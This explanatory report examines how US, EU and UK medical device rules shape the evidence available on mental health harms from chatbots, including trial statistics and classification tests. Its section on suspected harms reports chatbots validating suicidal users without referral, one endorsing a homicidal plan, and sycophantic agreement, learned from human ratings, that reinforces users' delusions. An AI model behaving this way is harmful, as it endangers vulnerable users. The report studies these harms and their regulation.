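# How medical device rules shape what we can learn about mental health harms from chatbots

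## What do device rules have to do with evidence of harm?

How much anyone can learn about mental health harms from chatbots depends partly on medical device law, the rules for products that diagnose or treat disease, because it requires some makers to collect evidence and leaves others free not to. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbots that run on large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text how to produce more of it) have come into common use. Many people now talk to them about low mood, panic, loneliness or thoughts of suicide, and researchers and clinicians suspect that some of these conversations do harm.

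Rejoyn is a smartphone app, not a chatbot, that doctors prescribe to adults who have major depressive disorder and already take an antidepressant. Over six weeks, the patient does 18 memory exercises with emotional faces and 18 short lessons from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, requires clinical data for this type of software, so the drug company behind Rejoyn, Otsuka, ran a trial named Mirai. It randomly assigned 386 people to Rejoyn or to a sham app with a dummy memory task and no CBT. The summary that the FDA (2024) published with its clearance letter gives counts of adverse events (any harmful occurrence during the study, whether or not the app caused it), worsening depression and suicidality.

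A person with the same depression can also describe it to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not have to run a trial before releasing ChatGPT, and device law does not require the company to track what happens to people who use it this way. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI figure of over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in September 2025.

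Only some of those users turn to it for their mental health, and survey estimates of how many vary, mostly because the questions differ. In a poll of 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, the health policy organisation KFF found that 16% had used AI in the past year for mental health information or advice. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that one in ten adults use chatbots for emotional support, and one in five of those under 30. KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults...* (2026) reports that a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* found 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, among those aged 12 to 21. Even the lowest of these figures means some 25 million American adults, compared with the 194 people to whom Otsuka gave Rejoyn.

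### The products and the terms

Three kinds of chatbot matter here. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is built for any task. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, is built to act as a friend or partner. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) distinguishes the two by their design and marketing, and adds that people use both for emotional support. A therapy chatbot is built to deliver psychological support or treatment. In a health advisory, the American Psychological Association (2025) gives the examples of Woebot, which reportedly follows fixed rules, and Sonia, which generates its replies with a language model.

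These categories describe what makers built, which often differs from how people use it. According to the same advisory, companies did not create general-purpose chatbots to deliver mental health care or wellness apps to treat psychological disorders, but people frequently use both for these purposes.

A medical device is a product whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease, though the exact wording of the definition differs by country. Intended use is the purpose a regulator attributes to the product, based mainly on the maker's claims, labels and design, so two programs that produce similar replies can have a different legal status. Software that meets the definition of a medical device without being part of a physical device is called software as a medical device (SaMD). A digital therapeutic is software that a company sells as a treatment for a diagnosed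 condition, often on prescription. Rejoyn is both SaMD and a digital therapeutic.

In US policy, a general wellness product is a low-risk product for healthy living that the FDA does not regulate as a device. A regulator can also decide not to enforce a requirement that legally applies, which is called enforcement discretion. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) gives the example of an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises.

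Premarket authorisation is the regulator's permission to sell a device, given after it reviews evidence. The FDA has three main routes to it. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device is safe and effective independently of any other product. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. Devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on the market can use the 510(k) route. Rejoyn took this last route, with reSET, an app for substance use disorder, as the earlier device. Its maker, Otsuka, still could not rely on reSET's data. For this class of therapy software, the FDA requires each maker to describe a validated model of behavioural therapy for the disorder and to provide clinical data validating the model as implemented in the app.

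By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI. A year later the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, confirmed in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* that the FDA had still not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Premarket review has therefore not yet made public any safety evidence on chatbots.

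Postmarket monitoring means collecting data on a device's safety and performance once people are using it. Manufacturers, importers and health facilities must report certain adverse events to the FDA, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. This can produce little data. For example, the FDA's public database lists two reports, from 2022 and 2025, for the type of therapy software that includes reSET. Neither identifies a fault in the software, and the medical problems reported include an irregular heartbeat and low blood sodium, which CBT lessons are unlikely to cause. So few reports could mean that the software is safe, that few people used it, or that few people think to report problems with an app.

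### Who must collect data, and who may see it

A company that sells a medical device must give the regulator the evidence it asks for. The regulator sees the whole submission but publishes only a summary. A company whose product is not a device does not have to submit this evidence, so the regulator has nothing to publish.

Research law works differently, because it sets conditions for studies but never requires anyone to do one. In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people, must approve many studies before they begin. Most of this comes from the Common Rule, a regulation that covers research that the federal government funds or that comes under the rule in some other way. It exempts some categories of research from most of its requirements. Anyone who wants to test an unauthorised device on people may also need the FDA's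 permission, called an investigational device exemption (IDE). A university psychologist who plans to try a chatbot as a treatment for depression has to consider all of these rules, whereas a company that pays for an analysis of its own conversation logs can fall outside the Common Rule altogether.

Company policy governs most of the data that exist. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how often users show signs of serious trouble. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally raised mood and energy), 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI wrote the definitions, built the detection system,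 recruited the clinicians who checked its work, and chose which results to publish. It warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI has verified them.

Government agencies, like everyone else, have limited information about harms from chatbots. Legis1 reported that in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, how they measure and reduce potential harms to children and teenagers from chatbots that act as companions. If these companies had been device makers, the FDA would already have had some of the answers.

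### The harms that researchers suspect

Diel and colleagues searched five databases and read 119 papers on harm from chatbots. They identified 22 types of risk in the 32 papers that discuss the risks in general terms, from suicidality to the sudden shutdown of a service people rely on. Experts worry about these harms, but most have not yet been measured. Five of the suspected harms would show up as changes in a user's health or care, the kind of effects device regulators deal with.

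The first is a mishandled suicidal crisis, in which someone tells a chatbot they want to die and its replies fail to address the danger, express sympathy for the plan or give information about methods. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected 18 documented cases in which chatbot conversations contributed to severe outcomes, three for each of six conditions. They describe teenagers who confided suicidal thoughts and received emotional validation but no referral to anyone who could help.

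The second harm is reinforced delusions, for which *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbots learn to agree. A user with a suspicious idea gets a confident reply that supports it and returns with a firmer version. Because the chatbot generates each reply from the conversation so far, its next reply supports the idea more strongly.

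To test whether the loop could occur, the group had one copy of the model GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot, for ten turns at a time. Over 300 such conversations, paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. No human took part, so the result is evidence about the software's tendencies but doesn't show how a real person would respond. The group expects people with psychosis to be more vulnerable because they are prone to forming confident beliefs on little evidence. Two members also report similar dynamics among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in their UK clinics.

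Another harm is dependence, which OpenAI's useful working definition describes as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. A closely related harm is the worsening of symptoms the person already had. Wei (2025), in testimony at a US House hearing, listed loneliness and social withdrawal among the risks. Dohnány and colleagues give a reason to expect this in socially anxious people. A chatbot cannot reject them, so they may come to prefer it and lose the practice with other people through which they would recover.

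The last suspected harm, delayed care, is the hardest to see. A person who feels somewhat better after talking to a chatbot may put off seeing a doctor. The closest evidence concerns health in general. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 5,500 US adults. Among recent users of AI for health information, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not. But more than half of respondents said they used AI to supplement care, before or after seeing a doctor. These answers don't show whether anyone went without treatment they needed. Other people may not notice when someone delays care, since nearly two-thirds of the young users in the *JAMA Pediatrics* study had told nobody.

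Dependence, worsening symptoms and delayed care are probably the common harms, and they develop gradually. Suicide attempts and psychotic episodes are rare and come on more suddenly, but the conversations that lead up to them can be very long. In one of the 18 cases, a chatbot endorsed a user's homicidal plan over more than 5,000 messages. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages.

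### Why an efficacy trial misses rare harms

Requiring the companies to run trials, as Otsuka did, would help with some of these harms but do very little for others because of the numbers involved.

An efficacy trial tests whether a treatment helps patients on average. In Mirai, depression scores fell about two points more on a 60-point scale among people using Rejoyn than among people using a sham app. A few hundred participants are enough to look for a difference like that, because every participant's score helps to estimate it. A rare harm is harder to detect in a trial of that size, because almost none of the participants will experience it.

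Suppose 100 people use a chatbot in a trial and none has a psychotic episode. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no episodes would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. By the usual 95% standard, seeing no episodes in 100 people is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. For n participants, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for the rate p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

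Mirai's investigators judged that Rejoyn caused none of the adverse events among the 187 people who used it. By the rule of three, the true rate of adverse events caused by the app could still be as high as about 1.6%. That rate would mean 16 people for an app with a thousand patients and 160,000 for a chatbot with ten million users in distress.

Mirai also reported counts for one serious outcome. During treatment, 6 of the 187 people with Rejoyn reported clinically important suicidality, against 9 of the 186 with the sham. These counts don't rule out an increase in risk, because a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from 5.6 percentage points in the app's favour to 2.4 points against it. With groups of this size, Rejoyn would have had to raise the rate from 4.8% to about 13% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

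Now take a harm at the scale that matters for chatbots. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would have a given crisis over the study period anyway, and the chatbot raises that to 2 in 1,000. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level (the accepted risk of a false alarm) and 0.84 to 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect of this size). With 0.001 and 0.002 the answer is about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all. The whole comparison would then rest on some 24 events in one group and 47 in the other. If the chatbot raised the rate by half instead of doubling it, to 1.5 in 1,000, the study would need about 78,000 per group.

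A trial the size of Mirai could not detect one extra crisis for every 1,000 users. At that rate, the 8.2 million young Americans who asked chatbots for mental health advice in 2025 would have 8,200 extra crises.

Gradual harms are far easier to detect. By the same formula, a trial would need about 290 people per group to detect a rise in some form of problematic use from 20% to 30% of participants. An ordinary trial could do this if it measured problematic use and ran long enough.

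### What a study of harm needs

A study has to meet five requirements before its results can say much about harm.

1. A count of users. Eighteen documented cases, or two reports in an FDA database, cannot become a risk until someone knows how many people used the product, and for how long. Companies hold these counts. Outsiders mostly estimate them from surveys, where the answer can move from one adult in ten to one in three with the wording of the question: the higher figure comes from John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, who used a broad definition of emotional support at a panel in January 2026.

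2. A comparison group. People turn to a chatbot when they feel bad, so some of them will get worse, and others better, whatever it replies. In Mirai the depression scores of people with the sham app fell by 6.7 points over six weeks without any of the active treatment. Nine of them reported serious suicidality as well. Had Otsuka given everyone Rejoyn and simply watched, it could have credited the app with all of the improvement, or blamed it for all of the suicidality.

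3. Measured outcomes. OpenAI's weekly percentages count signs in conversations, and what became of the users afterwards is a separate question. The signs are also hard to count. Imagine a detector that finds every one of the 15 users in 10,000 who show indicators of suicidal planning, and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 of the rest. It would add 10 false alarms, so two flags in five would be mistaken. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. At the same January panel, which National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* summarises, Torous said that the field has neither an agreed list of harms nor methods to measure them, and that researchers concentrate on deaths by suicide while less severe harms go unstudied. A harm study therefore has to fix its outcomes in advance, and take them from the person or from medical records.

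4. Follow-up that is long enough. Mirai's participants had six weeks of treatment and four more of observation. That may be adequate for a fixed course of 18 sessions. A chatbot has no last session, and an attachment that displaces friends, or a decision to put off treatment, may take many months to do damage.

5. People at risk among the participants. Investigators often leave out the most vulnerable patients for good ethical reasons, and then learn nothing about them. According to the interview *Inside Rejoyn*, the key exclusions in Mirai were a psychotic or bipolar disorder at any time in life, depression that had resisted treatment, and a significant risk of suicide. Everyone in the trial was also already taking an antidepressant, so it could not have picked up people who use an app in place of a doctor. Diel and colleagues find a similar mismatch in earlier reviews of chatbots as clinical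 tools: those studies typically had clinical oversight or extra safeguards, whereas much of the reported harm comes from people using general-purpose chatbots on their own. Age is a further gap. Mirai's youngest participant was 22, a year older than the oldest people in the *JAMA Pediatrics* survey.

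## Which chatbots count as medical devices?

Only makers of medical devices owe a regulator evidence, so the definition of a device determines which companies have to look for harm. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all start from the maker's intended purpose for the product, so a chatbot that a company sells as a treatment for depression is a device in all three. The evidence the company owes ranges from a file it signs off itself to a full outside audit. The three systems also give different weight to how people use a product.

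### The US test

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product can be a device even if it isn't meant for disease, provided its maker intends it to affect the structure or any function of the body. This arguably includes apps that help healthy people relax or fall asleep. In December 2016, Congress narrowed the definition through the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes software that its maker intends for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle and that has no connection with diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease or condition.

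The FDA infers a maker's intent from the product's claims, labels and design, and from the circumstances in which the company distributes it. An advert that promises relief from depression can count for more than a disclaimer in the terms of service. How people use the product usually counts for less. But under the regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 801.4, a company's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose can also be evidence of intent.

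For products that are borderline medical devices, the FDA has a general wellness policy, which it last revised on 6 January 2026. *General Wellness* (2026) covers a product if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk to users and other people. The maker may claim that the product promotes relaxation, manages stress or boosts self-esteem, as long as the claim doesn't mention a disease. The maker may name a disease if it claims only that a healthy lifestyle may reduce the risk of the disease or help people live well with it, and if medical opinion generally accepts the link. The FDA's example is software that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety". A claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder falls outside the policy. A company can therefore market to much the same anxious customers inside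 or outside the policy, depending on how it words its claims.

The January revision replaced a 2019 version, and some commentators saw it as a sign of deregulation. The law firm Honigman says in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* that the changes add flexibility in certain areas but are not a wholesale revision. Most of that flexibility concerns wearables that estimate blood pressure and similar values with a sensor on the skin. The policy does not mention AI, as Moen (2026) points out in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, published on an app vendor's website.

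One FDA passage might still exclude some chatbots from the wellness category. It lists features that disqualify a product, including references to specific diseases in the user interface, prompts that recommend a specific clinical action, and guidance on treatment. A chatbot that explains panic disorder and suggests exposure exercises does much of this in an ordinary conversation. However, the list appears among paragraphs on sensors, and applying it to all wellness software would conflict with the claim about living well with anxiety, which the FDA allows. The list probably covers only products with sensors, but a company with a wellness chatbot can't be certain of that.

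The low-risk condition is just as hard to apply to conversation. A product fails it if it is invasive or implanted, or if it involves a technology that may endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. The FDA's examples of failure are physical: sunlamps, skin lasers, implants and electrical stimulation of the nervous system. It is unclear whether a program that might reinforce a delusion belongs with them, and speakers disagreed about this before the agency's advisers in November 2025, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, whose consumer chatbot Ash helps people with stress and relationship problems, argued that generative-AI wellness products can remain low risk under the existing policy. He said that Ash repeatedly tells users it cannot diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, head of the research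 organisation NCHR, replied in effect that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

### The three tiers and what each maker owes

In practice, the FDA sorts software into three tiers of rising risk. At the same November meeting, Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gave a mental health example of each.

An app that sends daily motivational tips to reduce stress and encourage a positive outlook is not a medical device, so its maker has no obligations to the FDA.

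The middle tier holds devices under enforcement discretion, such as the "skill of the day" app for patients with a diagnosis and software that gives education, reminders or motivational guidance to people recovering from addiction. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* also places software that ties a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease in this tier, whereas software with no link to disease is outside the device definition by statute. The FDA could start regulating the skill-of-the-day app on its own initiative, but would need Congress to act before it could regulate motivational tips with no link to disease.

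These two tiers, though, produce the same amount of data about harm. The FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products meet the rules on premarket review, registration, labelling, manufacturing or adverse event reports. If a user of the skill-of-the-day app attempts suicide, the maker may have a legal duty to report it, but the FDA does not intend to enforce that duty. The agency also warns that inclusion under the wellness policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

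The FDA's active oversight starts with software such as computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders, which patients use alongside clinician-supervised outpatient treatment. Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, lists reSET and related products in this category, all available only on prescription. Their makers must meet the general controls that cover nearly every device: registration, a quality system, and reports of adverse events, corrections and withdrawals. They must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for a particular type of device. For behavioural therapy software, these include software validation, hazard analysis, labelling and well-controlled clinical trials.

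The agency expects such a trial to have a safety monitoring plan, outcomes the maker sets in advance, and a length that suits the course of the disorder. Makers typically compare the product with a sham, as Otsuka did, and the sham should match it in everything except the therapeutic element. Such a sham is easier to make for Rejoyn's memory exercises than for a chatbot, because a sham chatbot would still have to hold a conversation, and even a conversation without CBT may comfort or upset people. Scott told the committee that generative AI raises new questions about control groups and blinding. She also recommended ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, under which a maker lists possible hazards, such as a missed crisis or a misread symptom, and controls each one throughout the product's life.

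A therapy chatbot that runs on a language model would probably have to take the De Novo route, or premarket approval if the FDA judged it high-risk, because no earlier device is similar enough to it. The FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy. In successive versions of the case, the maker drops the prescription requirement, then lets the chatbot diagnose users by itself, and finally offers it for several conditions related to sadness, to people who may have no diagnosis and have seen no doctor. Many people already use general-purpose chatbots in a similar way, but the maker in the FDA's hypothetical would have to produce evidence first.

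### The current count

The FDA has still not authorised any generative-AI device for mental health, as the GAO's recent check confirmed. Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said in November 2025 that there were none among more than 1,200 devices with AI. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614, and Moen found no generative-AI product for a mental health condition when he checked it on the 29th. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) goes further, reporting that as of September no authorised device in any field of medicine used generative AI or a large language model. The FDA does not normally disclose pending or failed device applications, so we can't tell from these findings how many companies have applied.

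The FDA also has not settled what evidence it would want. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a planned guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, which Moen reports is on a list of documents still in development, with no date. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical device. It suggests a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on how doctors train, in which the maker would first test the product against benchmarks outside the clinic, then confirm the results in clinical use, and then monitor the product in proportion to its risk. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) counted hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion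 paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy.

### The EU test

In the EU, a maker must first determine whether its software qualifies as a device under the Medical Device Regulation, and then which risk class it falls into.

Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting, treating or alleviating disease. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, give the example of an ice lolly stick, which is a food accessory, although an identical stick is a medical device if a company sells it for holding down the tongue during an examination. The software must also do more with data than store, archive or communicate it or run a simple search. A language model always does more than that, so whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends on its intended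 purpose.

Rule 11 of the regulation then sets the class for most software. Software is in class IIa if it provides information that people use to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or IIb where a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. All other software is in class I. In practice, very little mental health software is in class I, because almost any that qualifies as a device informs a decision about treatment. The UK regulator, which has to explain the EU rules to companies that sell in Northern Ireland, concludes that almost all of it belongs in class IIa or higher.

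A device's class determines what evidence its maker must provide. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, a maker in class I writes technical documentation, may rely on published literature for its clinical evidence, and certifies the product itself. From class IIa upwards, the maker also needs its own quality management system and clinical evidence, both reviewed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government designates to check devices. The review covers a limited set of documents in class IIa and adds audits in class IIb. In class III the audits are full, and the maker normally has to run a clinical investigation of its own device. Makers in every class must manage risks, monitor the product after sale, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices of class IIa and above, which it treats as high-risk systems, whereas makers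 of most other chatbots need only tell users that they are talking to an AI.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the device regulation to put some software into lower risk classes. The UK regulator's July 2026 guidance still sets out Rule 11 as described here. A change would mostly affect makers of therapy chatbots, because the purpose test excludes general-purpose chatbots from the device rules regardless of class.

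Few makers of health chatbots seem to have gone through any of this. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a September 2024 count of 1,055 customised generative health chatbots. None was approved as a medical device in the EU, the United States or Australia, yet 59% were presented as medical experts, with words such as "Doctor" or "Therapist" in the name or description. On a plain reading of the rules, a name like that is evidence of a medical purpose.

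### The UK test

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has worked out the test for mental health software in more detail than the FDA or the EU. Under its *Digital Mental Health Technology*, last updated in July 2026, a product is a device if it has both a medical purpose and enough functionality.

A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task, such as monitoring or treating, and targets symptoms that are serious enough for a diagnosis or otherwise clinically relevant. In the MHRA's examples, a product for poor sleep has no medical purpose if its maker limits it to mild problems at the level of well-being, but it does if the maker says the poor sleep may be part of insomnia disorder or depression. Products that improve sleep and "can prevent common mental health conditions" also have a medical purpose, as do those that reduce stress for people with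 epilepsy.

As the epilepsy example shows, the MHRA treats help for people with a particular diagnosis as medical, even when their stress is mild. In the United States, by contrast, a maker can often stay within the wellness policy by claiming to help people live well with a disease.

The MHRA can also find that a product has a medical purpose when its label doesn't state one. The evidence can come from adverts, social media posts or the product's use in a National Health Service (NHS) programme. It can also come from a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which scores depression from 0 to 27, if people can continue using the product whatever their score. The agency suggests checking what typical users understand and monitoring how they use the product. In one of its examples, the website promises only well-being, but family doctors regularly recommend the app to people with moderate depression.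 The maker must either treat the app as a device or stop the medical use, which includes ensuring that professionals do not recommend it.

Functionality depends on what the software does with data. It is low if the software only stores information, passes messages on unchanged, shows fixed content like the chapters of a book, or does a calculation that users can easily check. It is high if the software personalises its output, uses a calculation that users cannot check, or uses AI. For example, a diary that plots PHQ-9 scores on a graph has low functionality, but one that also puts a red flag on scores well above the user's average has high functionality. The MHRA rates a sign-in form as low and a generative-AI chatbot that asks the same sign-in questions as high. It treats AI coaches, AI companions and AI therapists as a single function, also rated high. A companion chatbot such as Replika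 would therefore have high functionality, and whether it counts as a device would depend on its purpose.

Great Britain still classifies devices by older European rules that have no equivalent of Rule 11. Under these rules, software that supplies a diagnosis, or decisive information for one, is in class IIa, while software that provides therapy without diagnosing is generally in class I. The maker of class I software has to assess risks, gather evidence on safety and effectiveness, plan postmarket monitoring and report serious incidents. It certifies its own product and registers with the MHRA, so no outside body examines the evidence before patients use the software.

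However, Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, and many app stores treat the whole United Kingdom as one market, so the MHRA advises companies that sell through them to comply with both sets of rules. The light British class is therefore mainly useful to companies that can confine their product to England, Wales and Scotland, for example by selling directly to clinics there.

Britain is also still working out what counts as adequate evidence. The MHRA has sponsored a standard for clinical studies of digital mental health products, due in early 2027, covering control groups, safety outcomes and follow-up. It has also reworded the website of its Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a problem with a medicine or device, to make clear that the scheme accepts reports about mental health software.

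### Three products in three systems

Suppose a company sells a mood diary in which users rate their mood each evening and chat with a language model about their day. Its adverts promise help with everyday stress. Another company sells a bot that delivers CBT to adults with diagnosed depression, with no therapist involved. A third company makes a general-purpose chatbot that it has never advertised for mental health, and a user asks it how to stop a panic attack.

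| Product | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood diary with chat, for everyday stress | Not a device, if the FDA accepts that it is wellness software. The maker owes nothing. | Not a device. The maker must tell users that they are talking to an AI. | Not a device. The maker owes nothing under device law. |
| The same diary, with a claim that it may help people live well with anxiety | Probably under enforcement discretion. The maker owes nothing in practice. | Probably a device, class IIa or higher: risk file, clinical evidence, outside review, incident reports. | Probably a device, class I: risk file, clinical evidence that the maker certifies itself, incident reports. |
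| CBT bot for diagnosed depression | A device under active oversight: controlled trial, hazard analysis, premarket authorisation, adverse event reports. | A device, class IIa at the least and perhaps III: as above, with full audits and usually a clinical investigation in class III. | A device, class I unless it also diagnoses: as above, with self-certification. |
| General-purpose chatbot, asked about panic attacks | Not a device on the maker's claims. The maker owes nothing. | Not a device. The maker must tell users that they are talking to an AI. | Probably not a device. The maker owes nothing under device law. |

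The diary gets the same answer everywhere as long as its maker claims only to help with everyday stress. Britain counts the chat function as high functionality, but the product still lacks a medical purpose. If the maker adds a sentence about anxiety, the answers differ, because the FDA has a category for such claims and the European regulators do not. The American answer also depends on the FDA accepting that an open-ended chat is low risk, which it has not said in its policy.

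If the company added the PHQ-9 to the diary and told users that they seemed to have moderate depression, the diary's status in the United States would change too. The FDA counts software for assessing or monitoring psychiatric patients as a diagnostic device, and it would have to decide whether the risk was low enough not to enforce its device rules. In Britain, the diary might move from class I to class IIa, because an indicative diagnosis can be enough for the higher class when the user is a member of the public.

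The CBT bot is a device in all three systems, but they differ in how much evidence the maker must provide. Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Read literally, it puts the bot in class III, because a bot that misses a suicidal crisis could contribute to a death. Marsfeldt and colleagues also place software that treats people automatically, without clinical oversight, in that class. A company could argue for a lower class if a clinician reviewed the conversations, and notified bodies might well accept that argument. In Great Britain the same bot could be in class I, with or without the clinician. A bot that might need a full audit in Dublin could therefore go on sale in Manchester on its maker's own declaration that it meets the rules, provided the company did not sell it in Northern Ireland.

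The American maker of the CBT bot would have to satisfy the FDA before selling it, but that would not make the underlying language model a device. The FDA notes that these products may rely on foundation models (large general models that companies adapt to many tasks) that are not devices themselves. One company could therefore supply the same model for a CBT bot that needs a controlled trial and a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't.

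General-purpose chatbots fall outside medical device rules because their users, not their makers, supply the medical purpose. Ami Bhatt, who chaired the FDA's November 2025 committee meeting, said the committee would not focus on broadly available generative-AI tools. Marsfeldt and colleagues use general-purpose chatbots as their example of software that the EU regulation does not cover. A chatbot could become a medical device if its maker advertised it for panic attacks, and in the United States the maker's knowledge of how people use it might also count. OpenAI, for example, publishes estimates of how many of its users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning.

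Britain's rules are the least settled on this question. Because the MHRA considers how a product is actually used, it could in principle treat a general-purpose chatbot as a medical device if doctors recommend it to patients with panic disorder. But its guidance covers products that support mental health and well-being, and a general-purpose chatbot may not qualify. The MHRA's remedy would also be hard to apply. A company with a small well-being app can ask doctors to stop recommending it, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot has no practical way to ensure that nobody uses it for a medical purpose.

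## Do the rules discourage makers from measuring harm?

A company that tracks its users' mental health can turn its product into a medical device by doing so. Some developers and researchers therefore argue that device law rewards makers who don't look for harm. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether a product is a device depends on its intended purpose and on what its software does.
2. Measuring symptoms, alerting clinicians and publishing clinical results can all count as signs of a medical purpose.
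3. Device status is expensive.
4. A maker that wants to avoid the expense therefore does better if it doesn't measure.

The first step is correct in the United States, the EU and the UK. The second and third are only partly correct. The conclusion is the hardest to check because companies rarely announce that they have decided not to measure something.

### When a questionnaire makes a chatbot a device

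In a November 2026 paper, Marsfeldt and colleagues worked through the second step for the EU, using the case of a chatbot given to stroke patients when they leave hospital. It answers health questions, encourages patients to follow medical advice, and asks them to fill in questionnaires about their recovery. Two human-computer interaction researchers wrote ten design questions, such as whether the chatbot should offer advice unprompted, and judged how each possible answer would affect its legal status. Four legal scholars reviewed the judgments over three rounds until everyone agreed, and a stroke clinician then checked the result. These judgments are expert interpretation, and the group warns that regulators may disagree on some points.

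They concluded that the status of a questionnaire depends on what the chatbot does with the answers.

| What the chatbot does with the answers | Likely EU status |
|---|---|
| Collects them for a registry, research or quality improvement, with no effect on any individual's care | Not a device |
| Passes them to the patient's clinician without interpreting them | Class I |
| Gives the clinician a score that the clinician cannot check | Class IIa |
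| Shows the patient a score or an interpretation | Class IIa or higher |
| Suggests a diagnosis or treatment to the patient, with no clinician involved, where suicide is a risk | Possibly class III |

The first row covers much of what a study of harm needs. A company with a well-being chatbot could send 10,000 users a depression questionnaire every month and publish the share who got much worse. On this reading, the chatbot would stay outside the device rules even if the company knew who had given which answers. The company would still have to comply with EU data protection law, which usually means asking for explicit consent to use health data.

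The MHRA is stricter, since giving users the PHQ-9 may indicate a medical purpose unless the scores limit who can use the product. A maker could avoid this by turning away people with high scores, but its data would then leave out the users most likely to come to harm.

In the United States, the regulatory risk comes mainly from what a company says about its results. A wellness company can ask its users about depression, but advertising that their depression scores fell would be a claim about a disease.

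### The safeguard dilemma

Questions about suicide create another problem. The last item of the PHQ-9 asks how often in the past two weeks the person has thought about being better off dead or about hurting themselves. When hospitals sent questionnaires by post, the answers took weeks to come back and nobody expected an immediate response. Marsfeldt and colleagues argue that because a chatbot receives the answer at once, people may see a failure to respond as neglect.

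If the chatbot is a device, its maker must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them, and users will foreseeably disclose self-harm to a chatbot that asks about it. If the chatbot is not a device, its maker may still be liable under national law for ignoring such disclosures, because most EU countries recognise a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. But some safeguards are themselves medical functions, so adding one to respond to disclosures can bring the chatbot under the device rules.

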